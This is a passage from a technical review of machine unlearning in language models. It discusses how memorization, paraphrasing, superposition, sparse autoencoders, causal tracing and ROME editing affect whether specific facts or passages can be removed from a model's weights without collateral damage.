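These numbers overstate the contrast somewhat. The score for altered prompts is the best of roughly a thousand attempts per passage, while the original prompt was tried only once. Some of the longer prompts included up to 20 tokens of the text the model was supposed to have forgotten. Gradient ascent ran for only ten steps, so a longer run might have removed more, probably with more damage. Still, if a model can recite all 50 tokens when a few words of the prompt change, it has not lost the passage.

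*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) also bears on whether memorized text resists removal because of how the model stores it. It tested whether a sentence's resistance to gradient ascent could show that the sentence had been in the training data of OLMo-2 1B. Once the researchers accounted for the sentence's starting loss, resistance provided almost no information. It scored 0.54 on a set of famous sentences and 0.40 on a set of 100 others, where 0.5 is guessing. This supports the previous section's explanation that well-learned text resists at first because the model assigns it a high probability. But the test stopped before performance on unrelated text began to get worse, so it does not show what would happen in a harsher run. It also compared sentences inside and outside the training data, not frequent and rare ones.

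### Natural stories and random strings

If recitation relies on general language ability, text that resembles the rest of the training data should be harder to remove than text that doesn't. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, who later wrote the Wikipedia retraining study, tested this in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained models with about 344 million weights on 20,000 stories that appeared once and 100 items that each appeared 128 times. In one version the repeated items were ordinary stories, and in the other each was a story with a string of random tokens, called a canary, attached.

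They then used two methods to look for the neurons responsible. Pruning trains a mask over the neurons to find the ones that matter for the repeated text. Integrated gradients scores each neuron by adding up the gradient as the neuron's activity rises from zero to its actual level. The researchers switched off the highest-scoring neurons and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated text, as intended, and on new stories, where a rise meant unwanted damage.

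Both methods raised the loss on the repeated text, so the neurons they found did help the model predict it. Removing natural stories caused more damage than removing canaries with either method. The difference was clearest with integrated gradients, which removed canaries very effectively with little damage but removed much less of the natural stories.

Part of that difference may come from using loss as the measure. A model cannot predict a string of random tokens it has never seen, so the loss on that string can rise a long way when the model forgets it. A model can predict a children's story fairly well without having seen it, so removing the story completely would raise the loss by less. This would make the removal of stories look weaker than it is, but it would not explain the greater damage to new stories. The training data was also unusual, since the repeated items made up nearly two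 fifths of all training sequences. In *Hubble*, the inserted texts made up at most 0.08% of the tokens.

Even so, the comparison separates likeness from repetition. Both kinds of text appeared 128 times, and they were not equally easy to remove.

### Why training may prefer shared features

Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a much simpler model, that training does not arrive at a solution in which memorized text is fully separate. The model is linear with two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, so its behavior depends only on the product W = W₂W₁. They analyze training with a squared loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Varre and colleagues had shown that if W₂ starts at zero and the rows of W₁ start perpendicular to one another, W converges to the matrix with the smallest sum of squared entries, written ‖W‖², among those that fit all the training data.

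Let W* be the smallest solution without the memorized example, and δ the correction to the output that this example needs. Suppose the example also has a private feature v, of length 1, that no other example activates. A perfectly separated solution would put the whole correction on that feature:

W_sep = W* + δvᵀ, with ‖W_sep‖² = ‖W*‖² + ‖δ‖²

The example would then be easy to remove, since subtracting δvᵀ affects nothing else. But spreading the correction over features the model already uses can produce a smaller matrix.

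A case with two weights shows why. Suppose the memorized text activates its private feature with strength 1 and a shared feature with strength s, and the output has to rise by δ. The weight changes a (private) and b (shared) must satisfy a + sb = δ. The choice that makes a² + b² smallest is

a = δ / (1 + s²), b = sδ / (1 + s²)

If s = 1, each weight takes half of the correction, and the sum of squares is δ²/2, compared with δ² if the whole correction went to the private feature. If s = 0, as it might be for a random string, the whole correction does go to the private feature. The more a text resembles others, the more of its memorization ends up in shared weights.

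The general proof uses the same idea. If W* has rank r (the number of independent directions it uses), the spread-out solution adds at most 2‖δ‖²/r to ‖W*‖². When r is greater than 2, this is less than ‖δ‖², so the separated solution is not the smallest and gradient flow does not converge to it. The proof also assumes that the model can fit the other examples with shared features alone, that W* is small in each of its directions, and that δ is longer than 1 and perpendicular to all outputs of W*.

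The theorem rules out perfect separation but does not quantify the overlap or the damage that removal would cause. It also assumes that a spread-out solution exists that still fits every other example exactly. In a large dataset, many other texts constrain the shared features, which may leave less room to adjust them. Real transformers are also nonlinear and are trained with other losses and starting points.

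The argument doesn't depend on how often the text is repeated. The smallest matrix that fits the data is the same whether the text appears once or 128 times, because extra copies only make the model fit the text sooner. In this model, the overlap comes from the text's similarity to other texts.

Later in the paper, Ghosal and colleagues propose an architecture that gives each repeated text its own neurons during training.

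### How wording changes where a fact is encoded

A fact, unlike a passage, can be worded in any number of ways. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half.

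A model with 124 million weights, trained on one biography per person with the sentences always in the same order, memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the new questions correctly. Training on five differently worded biographies per person raised the score to 41%, and also varying the sentence order raised it to 96.6%. Five arrangements of the same six sentences, without rewording, brought it to 70%. Adding more identical copies did not help, and a model with 682 million weights that had read each biography 1,350 times still could not answer most of the questions.

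To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal representations at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to produce the employer from the facts that came before it. When the model had trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right as soon as the person's name appeared.

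Identical copies thus tied the fact to a whole sequence of words, and varied copies tied it to the name. The classifiers show where in the text the information becomes readable, but not which weights hold it. A fact that depends on many words could still be stored in few weights, and the reverse is also possible.

Other people's biographies can have the same effect. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. General text from Wikipedia and books did not help, so the extra data apparently has to resemble the biographies in form. A similar effect may explain why the email codes became easier to recall alongside frequently repeated ones. Training on many examples of one kind can teach a model to link a name with a certain type of fact, and the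 model may then need fewer exposures to store each new fact of that type.

This also helps explain why Krishnan and colleagues' models could answer questions about people with only one biography. The models had seen questions about other people during pretraining. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions into pretraining in the same way, accuracy with a single biography rose to 86.6%.

Wei and colleagues checked this on a larger scale in *Hubble*. In a model with 8 billion weights, they found that a person's details were easier to extract from the name alone after training on many paraphrases than on as many identical copies. But models that had read paraphrases of exam questions still failed the original questions.

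When a fact is tied to a name, a removal method may have a clear target, but many more prompts could bring the fact out than if it were tied to one fixed text. With a fixed text, a test made up of questions may find nothing even though the model can still recite the text.

### Removing facts learned in one wording or several

In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) tested which effect is stronger. They fine-tuned language models on invented facts, either about the lives and families of 100 people or about 200 authors. For each fact, the model saw either one wording or three paraphrases. They then applied gradient ascent or task vectors and tested the models on wordings the models had not seen.

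Each run produced a curve showing how much of the retain set the model still knew as its knowledge of the forget set fell, both as shares of their starting levels. The area under this curve would be 1 for removal without damage, and 0.5 if the model lost both at the same rate. The table gives the results for gradient ascent with one wording of each fact to be removed. In the lower three rows, the models had learned the facts from longer passages.

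| Form of the training text | Llama 2 7B, families | Gemma 2 2B, families | Llama 2 7B, authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wording for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Paraphrases for the forget set only | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Paraphrases for the retain set only | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Paraphrases for both | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Passages, removing single facts | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Passages, removing whole passages | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
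| Passages with one fact per sentence, removing single facts | 0.61 | 0.57 | not tested |

Paraphrasing only the forget set made selective removal harder, while paraphrasing only the retain set usually made it easier. Paraphrasing both sets improved the result in most settings. Results were broadly similar with task vectors and with a third model, Qwen3-4B. Several differences are small, and a gap of 0.01 is weak evidence.

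The design also mixes variety with exposure. A paraphrased fact appeared in three texts and an ordinary fact in one, and the models made the same number of passes through the data, so the paraphrased fact had three times as many exposures. Wu and colleagues treat the first comparison as partly a test of frequency. The study has no condition with three identical copies, which would have separated frequency from variety. The results for the forget set therefore agree with those of Krishnan and colleagues, but they don't show whether the number of exposures or the variety of wording was responsible.

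The benefit of paraphrasing everything also depends on the measure. Before removal, Llama's average probability for the correct answer to a newly worded question about the families was 0.47 after training on one wording and 0.68 after training on paraphrases. The areas in the table adjust for this difference. Wu and colleagues also recorded the model's score on the retain set once its score on the forget set had fallen to 0.1. With gradient ascent and one wording, the retain score was 0.16 after training on single wordings and 0.15 after training on paraphrases. With task vectors and three wordings, it was 0.22 and 0.25. So training on paraphrases gave a higher score before removal but about the same retain score afterwards.

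The best-supported finding is that extra exposure in varied wording makes removal easier when it covers the facts to keep (the retain set) and harder when it covers the facts to remove (the forget set), because it protects whichever facts receive it. This suggests that the difficulty of removing a fact depends on how well the model knows it relative to the facts around it.

### Facts that share a passage

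Because facts in ordinary text rarely come one at a time, Wu and colleagues also trained models on paragraphs that summarized everything about one person, each in three paraphrased versions. They then tried to remove a few of these facts from the models and keep the rest. For the family facts, gradient ascent scored 0.50 on Llama and 0.47 on Gemma, so the facts to be kept disappeared at least as fast as the others. Gradient difference, which adds a retain loss, did not solve the problem. It scored 0.56 on the same facts in Llama when it used one wording of each, and 0.52 when it used three. For the author facts, it scored about 0.47.

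Removing everything about a person was easier because the forget set then consisted of whole paragraphs. Such complete removal would suit someone who asks a developer to delete their entire personal record, but not someone who wants their home address removed and information about their career kept.

Wu and colleagues suggest that facts in the same paragraph are hard to separate because the model learns them together from overlapping wording. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a single name can come to encode all of a person's facts. But the name cannot be the whole explanation, because the score for removing single facts improved when the researchers gave each fact its own sentence and kept the names, facts and grouping into paragraphs the same. The score rose from 0.50 to 0.61 on Llama and from 0.47 to 0.57 on Gemma, but only from 0.54 to 0.58 on Qwen3-4B. All of these models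 learned the facts in fine-tuning, so it is uncertain whether the effect would be as large for facts from pretraining, which usually appear in many different passages.

This comparison is also the best test of the effect of repetition. Both kinds of paragraph came in three versions, and Llama and Gemma were trained on each kind for the same number of passes, so every fact had the same number of exposures. Only the surrounding sentences differed, and that difference determined whether gradient ascent could remove a fact selectively. Whether a developer can remove a piece of knowledge therefore depends not only on repetition but also on how much the text resembles other text, how varied its wording is, and which other facts share its sentences.

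## What superposition theory predicts for frequent and important features

Ghosal and colleagues proved that a memorized text that resembles other texts ends up partly in weights it shares with them. A related theory is about a network's internal representations. Each representation is a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, but text has far more properties worth representing, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Researchers call such a property a feature. Networks often seem to represent a feature as a direction, which means that they add a multiple of one particular list of numbers to the representation whenever the feature is present.

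A list of 1,000 numbers has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. A network that uses such a list to represent more than 1,000 features has to let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. The best-known model of superposition mostly predicts that frequent and important features overlap less with other features, which is the opposite of what one would expect if heavy training tangled a feature up with the rest.

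### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild them. Feature xᵢ is zero with probability 1 − pᵢ, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h is the compressed list, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Training minimizes the average of

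L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs. The activation probability p corresponds roughly to exposure frequency. A central capability would have both a high p and a high I, because it helps on many inputs and helps a lot.

To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. It equals 1 for a feature whose direction is at right angles to all others, and 0 for a feature the network ignores. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line have ½ each, and five that form a regular pentagon in a plane have ⅖ each.

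The simplest experiment had two features and one dimension. The researchers fixed the importance of the first feature at 1, varied that of the second from 0.1 to 10, and varied the activation probability of both together from 1 down to 0.01. In the three regions of the resulting "phase diagram", the network ignores the second feature, gives it the whole dimension, or has the two features share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The network represents only the more important feature when both are frequent, and they share once both are rare enough. The boundaries are sharp, and the sharing region widens as the features become rarer. In networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features started sharing first and the most important ones last.

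Another experiment changed the frequency of one of five equally important features, which formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When that feature became more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs. However, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that narrow networks of this kind ignore some features even when all features are identical.

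### Two features and one dimension

A short calculation shows where the boundary between sharing and not sharing comes from. Suppose that the two features are independent and the biases are zero. If feature 1 gets the dimension to itself, the network rebuilds it exactly and always outputs zero for feature 2. The mean square of a random value between 0 and 1 is ⅓, so the cost is

I₂ · p₂ / 3

If the features point in opposite directions, then h = x₁ − x₂. When only one of them is active, the ReLU recovers it exactly and outputs zero for the other. When both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is too low by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of that smaller value is ⅙, and both features are active with probability p₁p₂, so the cost is

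p₁ · p₂ · (I₁ + I₂) / 6

Sharing is therefore cheaper only while

p₁ < 2I₂ / (I₁ + I₂)

For I₁ = 1 and I₂ = 0.1, the limit is 0.18. If p₂ = 0.01 and feature 1 is active on 10% of inputs, the loss is 0.00018 with sharing and 0.00033 with a private dimension. If feature 1 is active on half of inputs, the loss with sharing rises to 0.00092, while the loss with a private dimension is still 0.00033.

The limit doesn't depend on p₂. Both losses arise only on inputs where feature 2 is active, so the limit depends on how likely feature 1 is to be active at the same time. The limit rises to 1 when the two features are equally important, and then sharing a direction gives a lower loss at any frequency below 1. So in this example, a frequent feature gets its own direction only if it is also more important than the other feature.

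The calculation compares only two arrangements. A bias would let the network output the average value of an ignored feature, which slightly reduces the error from ignoring it. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions another possibility, which Tom McGrath found for the version without biases. When both features are frequent and important, their directions can line up, so that the network keeps a blend of the two. Removing one from the compressed list would then remove the other, which is closer to the claim about heavy training.

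### Dividing capacity by importance

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analyze how a layer's limited capacity is best divided among features. A feature's capacity Cᵢ equals its dimensionality, and the capacities of all features add up to at most the number of dimensions. If more capacity never makes the loss worse, then in the best allocation a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would still lower the loss by more than this common amount at Cᵢ = 1, and it gets nothing if more capacity would lower the loss by less than this amount even at Cᵢ = 0.

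They solved the problem exactly for a network that has to output Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Capacity is then

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

cut off at 0 and 1. The threshold λ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The number k is the kurtosis, or average fourth power, of the features, which have mean 0 and variance 1. It is high when features are usually zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is nonzero with probability p and then equally likely to be positive or negative, with a fixed size, k = 1/p.

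With p = 0.1, features share dimensions if their importance lies between 0.22λ and λ, and a feature with importance 0.6λ gets about half a dimension. With p = 0.01, the lower bound falls to 0.02λ. Once p reaches ⅓, no features share dimensions, and each gets a full dimension or none. Every feature in this model is equally frequent, so the result supports the prediction about importance but doesn't show how frequent features differ from rare ones in the same network.

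### From private directions to removal

In these models, frequent and important features tend to get their own directions, while rare ones share directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws a similar but more tentative conclusion about networks in general, that frequent features "may require" cleaner directions. This runs against the simple claim that heavy training spreads a capability across the network. If a feature has its own direction, subtracting the part of h along that direction would remove the feature and leave every other feature unchanged. If two features share a direction with opposite signs, the same edit would delete both.

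But even with the opposite pair, a feature can be removed cleanly in the toy model. If an editor replaces h with zero whenever it is positive, feature 1 disappears and the output for feature 2 doesn't change on any input. The editor has to know which features share the line and which side each is on, and that is the hard part in a real network.

A feature can have a direction to itself and still depend on every neuron in a layer, because that direction can have a nonzero entry for each neuron. Superposition theory therefore predicts how entangled a frequent and important feature is with other features, but not how widely the network distributes a capability across neurons.

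The larger gap is that the toy model's predictions are about individual features, while a capability can depend on many. Arithmetic presumably needs features for digits, operators and intermediate results, some of them frequent and others rare, and many of them useful for other tasks too. Each feature in the toy model also has only one use, which is to be reproduced in the output. In a language model, a feature that marks text as French could have a private direction and still affect predictions about vocabulary, spelling and grammar in many later layers. Erasing it would leave the other features in that layer untouched but damage everything computed from it. Later computations are likely to use more useful features more often, so the importance that gives a feature a private direction in the toy model could also make its removal more damaging.

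The toy model has no later layers that compute anything new, and computing takes more room than storing. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on features that are either on or off. If only a few features are active at a time, the width needed to store them grows with the logarithm of their number, which is about 20 for a million features. A network that can compute any chosen list of "both A and B are on" combinations needs a width that grows roughly with the square root of the number of combinations, which is 1,000 for a million. Both figures leave out constant factors. A network short of room for computation might divide its width differently from one that only stores features.

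A training experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which the survey also covers, gives some evidence of this. They trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they raised errors to the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The features occurred just as often in both cases, so whether they shared neurons depended on how training penalized errors.

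### Real words and real language models

Words in real text do not occur independently, unlike the features in the basic toy model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of network on Wikipedia text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of text. The researchers counted a word as recovered if a readout explained at least half of its variance. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words. Another 4,073 words could be recovered only with a nonlinear readout, which can filter out interference.

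This partly fits the prediction, because the frequent words were easier to read out, but not all of them had directions free of overlap with other words. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, a linear readout recovered 98% of the variance in the month names, although no two of their directions were at right angles. The months occur in similar texts, so their overlap helped to reconstruct them. Elhage and colleagues had already found that features that occur together get separate directions if there is enough room, neighboring directions if there is less room, and a single merged direction if there is very little.

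The word "Beatles" illustrates how such overlap could affect removal. It was not frequent enough to get a nearly independent direction. The network rebuilt it poorly when it was the only word in the input, but fairly well in real passages, where related words such as the band members' surnames supplied part of the signal. The network uses the same matrix to compress and to rebuild, so "Beatles" also helps it rebuild the surnames, and erasing the direction for "Beatles" would make them harder to recover. In this model, erasing a word risks damaging knowledge of the words that occur with it, and the risk is greater for a moderately rare word than for one with its own direction.

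Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained toy networks on features that were equally important, with a few much more frequent than the rest. The outcome depended heavily on weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks the weights a little at each step. With enough weight decay, a network with m dimensions gave separate directions to roughly the m most frequent features and ignored the others. When the researchers reversed weight decay, so that it pushed the length of every direction toward 1, the networks represented all features. The frequent features had longer directions that overlapped less, which made those directions nearly but not fully private. This group could include up to about m²/2 features, or some 450 in a network with 30 dimensions.

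Liu and colleagues then examined four families of real language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They looked at the last matrix in each model, which has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. No token's direction had length zero, so every token was represented. The directions must overlap, because each vocabulary has at least 50,000 tokens and the directions have at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. At m = 4,096, erasing one token's direction would weaken the reading of another by only about 0.02% on average.

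That average covers mostly unrelated tokens, and the results for the months suggest that related tokens overlap much more. The measurement on real models also does not separate common tokens from rare ones, so it cannot show whether frequency affects overlap. Only the toy networks directly support the claim that frequent features overlap less.

### Removing features from language models

Nobody has a list of the features inside a language model, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's internal representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A penalty on active dictionary entries keeps their number small. If an entry corresponds to the unwanted knowledge, a developer can turn it down while the model runs.

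Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They fine-tuned four models on the benchmark and trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 entries on every layer. For each of 19 authors, they ranked the entries by how much more active they were on questions about that author than on questions about others. They then reduced the activity of the top 50 to 500 entries, cutting the highest-ranked entry to about 2% of its normal activity and the others by less.

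They measured selectivity as the rise in loss on the forget set divided by the rise on the retain set, so 1 means equal damage to both. They also measured the share of active entries that were active on both sets. The table gives both measures for three dictionary sizes, with selectivity averaged over layers.

| Model | Selectivity: 4K | 16K | 64K | Shared entries: 4K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
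| GPT-2 Small | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 90% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.1 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 90% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 94% | 34% | 33% |

In the two larger models, bigger dictionaries made removal much more selective. Hatua and colleagues attribute this to better separation between the features of the two sets. Shared entries do become fewer in the three larger models, but the decreases don't match the gains in selectivity well. In GPT-2 Large, selectivity rose from 1.1 to 4.3 between 8,000 and 16,000 entries, while the proportion of shared entries fell only from 89% to 87%. In Llama, selectivity kept rising after 16,000 entries although the proportion of shared entries barely changed. Another possible reason is that a larger dictionary makes the SAE's copy of the model's internal representation more accurate. The model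 runs on this copy, and errors in it raise the loss on both sets and pull selectivity toward 1.

Even the best result is far from clean removal, because the loss on the retain set still rose by about a sixth as much as the loss on the forget set. The experiment also did not vary how often the models had seen each author, so it does not test the main prediction. And because the method leaves the weights unchanged, removing the SAE brings the knowledge back.

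Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* and use the SAE only as a detector. A simple classifier checks the SAE's entries while the model writes, and when it detects a forbidden subject, the model answers "I don't know." Otherwise the model runs unchanged, so any collateral damage comes from false alarms. The method greatly lowered scores on questions about cyberattacks, while the score on MMLU, the general exam, stayed within 1% of the original. It restricts access to the knowledge but doesn't remove it, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the detector. But the results suggest that a detector can recognize a subject from a model's internal representations even where removing the subject from the weights would do damage.

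Recognizing a feature is often easier than removing it. Shi and colleagues describe a study of image generators by Cassano and colleagues. SAEs found the unwanted concepts, but turning them down left visible flaws in 43% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% or 2% without the edit. When the researchers used one of the SAEs only to find the affected parts of the image and replaced those parts, the share of images with flaws fell from 57% to 16%.

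A more successful case from the survey involved gender, which is presumably a frequent feature. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's internal representations, using data in which gender revealed the profession. A person then inspected the 67 SAE entries that most affected the classifier in Pythia-70M and switched off the 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the lowest-scoring group rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random entries had no effect. In the larger Gemma 2 2B, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 18% to 50%. The study measured the edit's effect on one classifier, not on the model's ability to write.

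Gender seems to have reached the classifier through many entries, but this does not show that the model itself spreads gender out, because an SAE can split one feature into several. Makelov and colleagues built artificial data from only two features and found that a dictionary of 1,000 randomly chosen entries met the SAE training objective better than the best dictionary with two. An SAE can also leave gaps. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found an entry that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", because the entry for "short" carried that information instead. Switching off the general entry would remove the feature for most words beginning with S but not for "short".

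A dictionary entry incurs the penalty on every input where its feature is active, so, as Shi and colleagues explain, the SAE may do better by leaving out a feature that is active on many inputs. The method could not then remove that feature, because it only turns down entries in the dictionary. If the method failed on a very frequent feature, the SAE might have left it out, even if the model gave it a direction of its own.

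## Whether knowledge can be located, and whether locating it helps removal

A developer could try to remove a fact from the weights, instead of suppressing it with an SAE, by finding the weights that store it and changing only those. This works only if a fairly small set of weights stores the fact and editing them is more effective than editing others. The first condition fails if heavy training spreads a capability through the whole network. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly on facts and memorized passages.

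### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing. Given the start of a sentence that places the Space Needle downtown, the model GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual, and the researchers save its internal representation of every token at every layer.
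2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject's name before the first layer. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved representation, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

The importance of that representation is the probability of the correct answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

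Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single representation, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only what an MLP layer had added at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

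They tested this by rewriting facts with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the second weight matrix of one MLP, W, as a memory. The subject's name produces a pattern of neuron activity k, the key, and the layer responds by adding the value Wk to the representation. An optimizer first finds a value v* that makes the model give the new answer. ROME then changes the matrix to

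Ŵ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where k* is the subject's key and C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. The new matrix maps k* exactly to v*. For any other key k, the output shifts by

(v* − Wk*) · (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

so the damage to other knowledge depends on how much its keys overlap with k*.

This formula's result does not depend on how often the edited subject appears in the text. If k* occurs n more times, C becomes C + nk*k*ᵀ, which only multiplies C⁻¹k* by a constant that cancels in the fraction. In this idealized memory, then, the same change to a value disturbs other facts equally whether the subject is common or rare. In a real model, a famous subject probably has more neighbors with similar keys, which would make the edit riskier.

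After an edit with ROME, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard set of questions. But ROME was built to replace answers, and a model that gives a new answer may still store the old one.

### Editing works where tracing finds little

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit a model. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. ROME and a related editing method usually edit layers between 4 and 9 in this model, but the strongest traces for many facts were in other layers, for example 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

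The strength of a fact's trace at a layer barely predicted how well ROME edited the fact there. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. If an edit worked by changing the place that holds the fact, it should have succeeded more often where the trace was strong.

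This comparison is limited because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer, the goal closest to unlearning. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

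They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that training happens to use some of them. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a fact equally well. Because every layer adds to the same running representation, an edit in one layer can also override what several others contribute. Such an edit can change the model's answer but may leave the original fact in place, and this study scored only the answers.

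### Neurons that several passages share

Causal tracing might be a poor way to find a location. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) compared five other methods on cases where the location was known. Each MLP neuron has a value vector, a list of numbers that it adds to the representation in proportion to its activity. The researchers made a model memorize one new sentence by changing only a random 0.1% of these vectors, then tested how well each method found the neurons whose vectors they had changed.

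The best method overall, Hard Concrete, learns a nearly on-or-off mask over all neurons at once. When it could select 0.5% of the neurons, it found 68% to 94% of the right ones, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% for random selection. So if a memory is concentrated in a few neurons, good methods can find most of them.

Chang and colleagues then applied the methods to passages that models had memorized during pretraining, and switched off the selected neurons in every layer except the lowest. For Hard Concrete, the table shows how many percentage points the model's token prediction accuracy fell.

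| Model | Neurons switched off | Target passage | Other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1% | 34.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.5% | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 29.0 | 3.7 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.5% | 53.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.1% | 29.2 | 3.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.5% | 57.7 | 14.7 |

Switching off random neurons made almost no difference, so the selected ones did matter for the target, but also for other passages. In the largest model, switching off five times as many neurons doubled the effect on the target and almost quadrupled the damage to other passages.

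The damage was mostly to related text. In GPT-2 XL, removing one mailing address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses, and removing a passage from the Bible, Shakespeare or other poetry affected its memory of the others. Chang and colleagues note that some web pages collect quotations from different books and poems, so the model may have learned these passages together. They leave open whether the model uses shared neurons for related passages or the method fails to separate them.

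They also tested how memory is distributed over the layers of GPT-2 XL. Switching off a fixed number of neurons erased more of a passage when the neurons were spread over 47 layers than when they were all in one. The only exception was layer 1, where switching off neurons also greatly damaged the other passages. So a memorized passage in this model seems to be distributed over many layers and partly entangled with similar passages.

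### Backup components

Distributed storage can also cause tests to miss where knowledge is stored. If either of two layers can supply the answer "Paris" on its own, disabling one leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that disables one layer at a time makes both look unimportant. A test that restores one layer at a time, as causal tracing does, makes both look important. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, compare such redundant components to an OR gate, which is on when at least one of its inputs is on. If the answer instead needs both layers together, the two tests give the opposite results.

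A backup may also be inactive until something fails. A later layer could add the answer only when earlier layers have not, so it would take over after an edit to those layers. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

The experiments by Chang and colleagues provide tentative evidence of such interactions. One of their five methods switches off each neuron separately and ranks the neurons by how much worse the model then predicts the passage. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the top 0.5% of neurons in this ranking lowered accuracy on the passage by 46 points, compared with 57 for Hard Concrete. On the sentences with a known location, the one-at-a-time method found 32% of the right neurons in that model, and Hard Concrete found 68%. The effects of single neurons evidently do not add up to the effect of removing them together. Redundancy would produce this pattern, but so would other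 interactions between neurons.

### Removal with a known location

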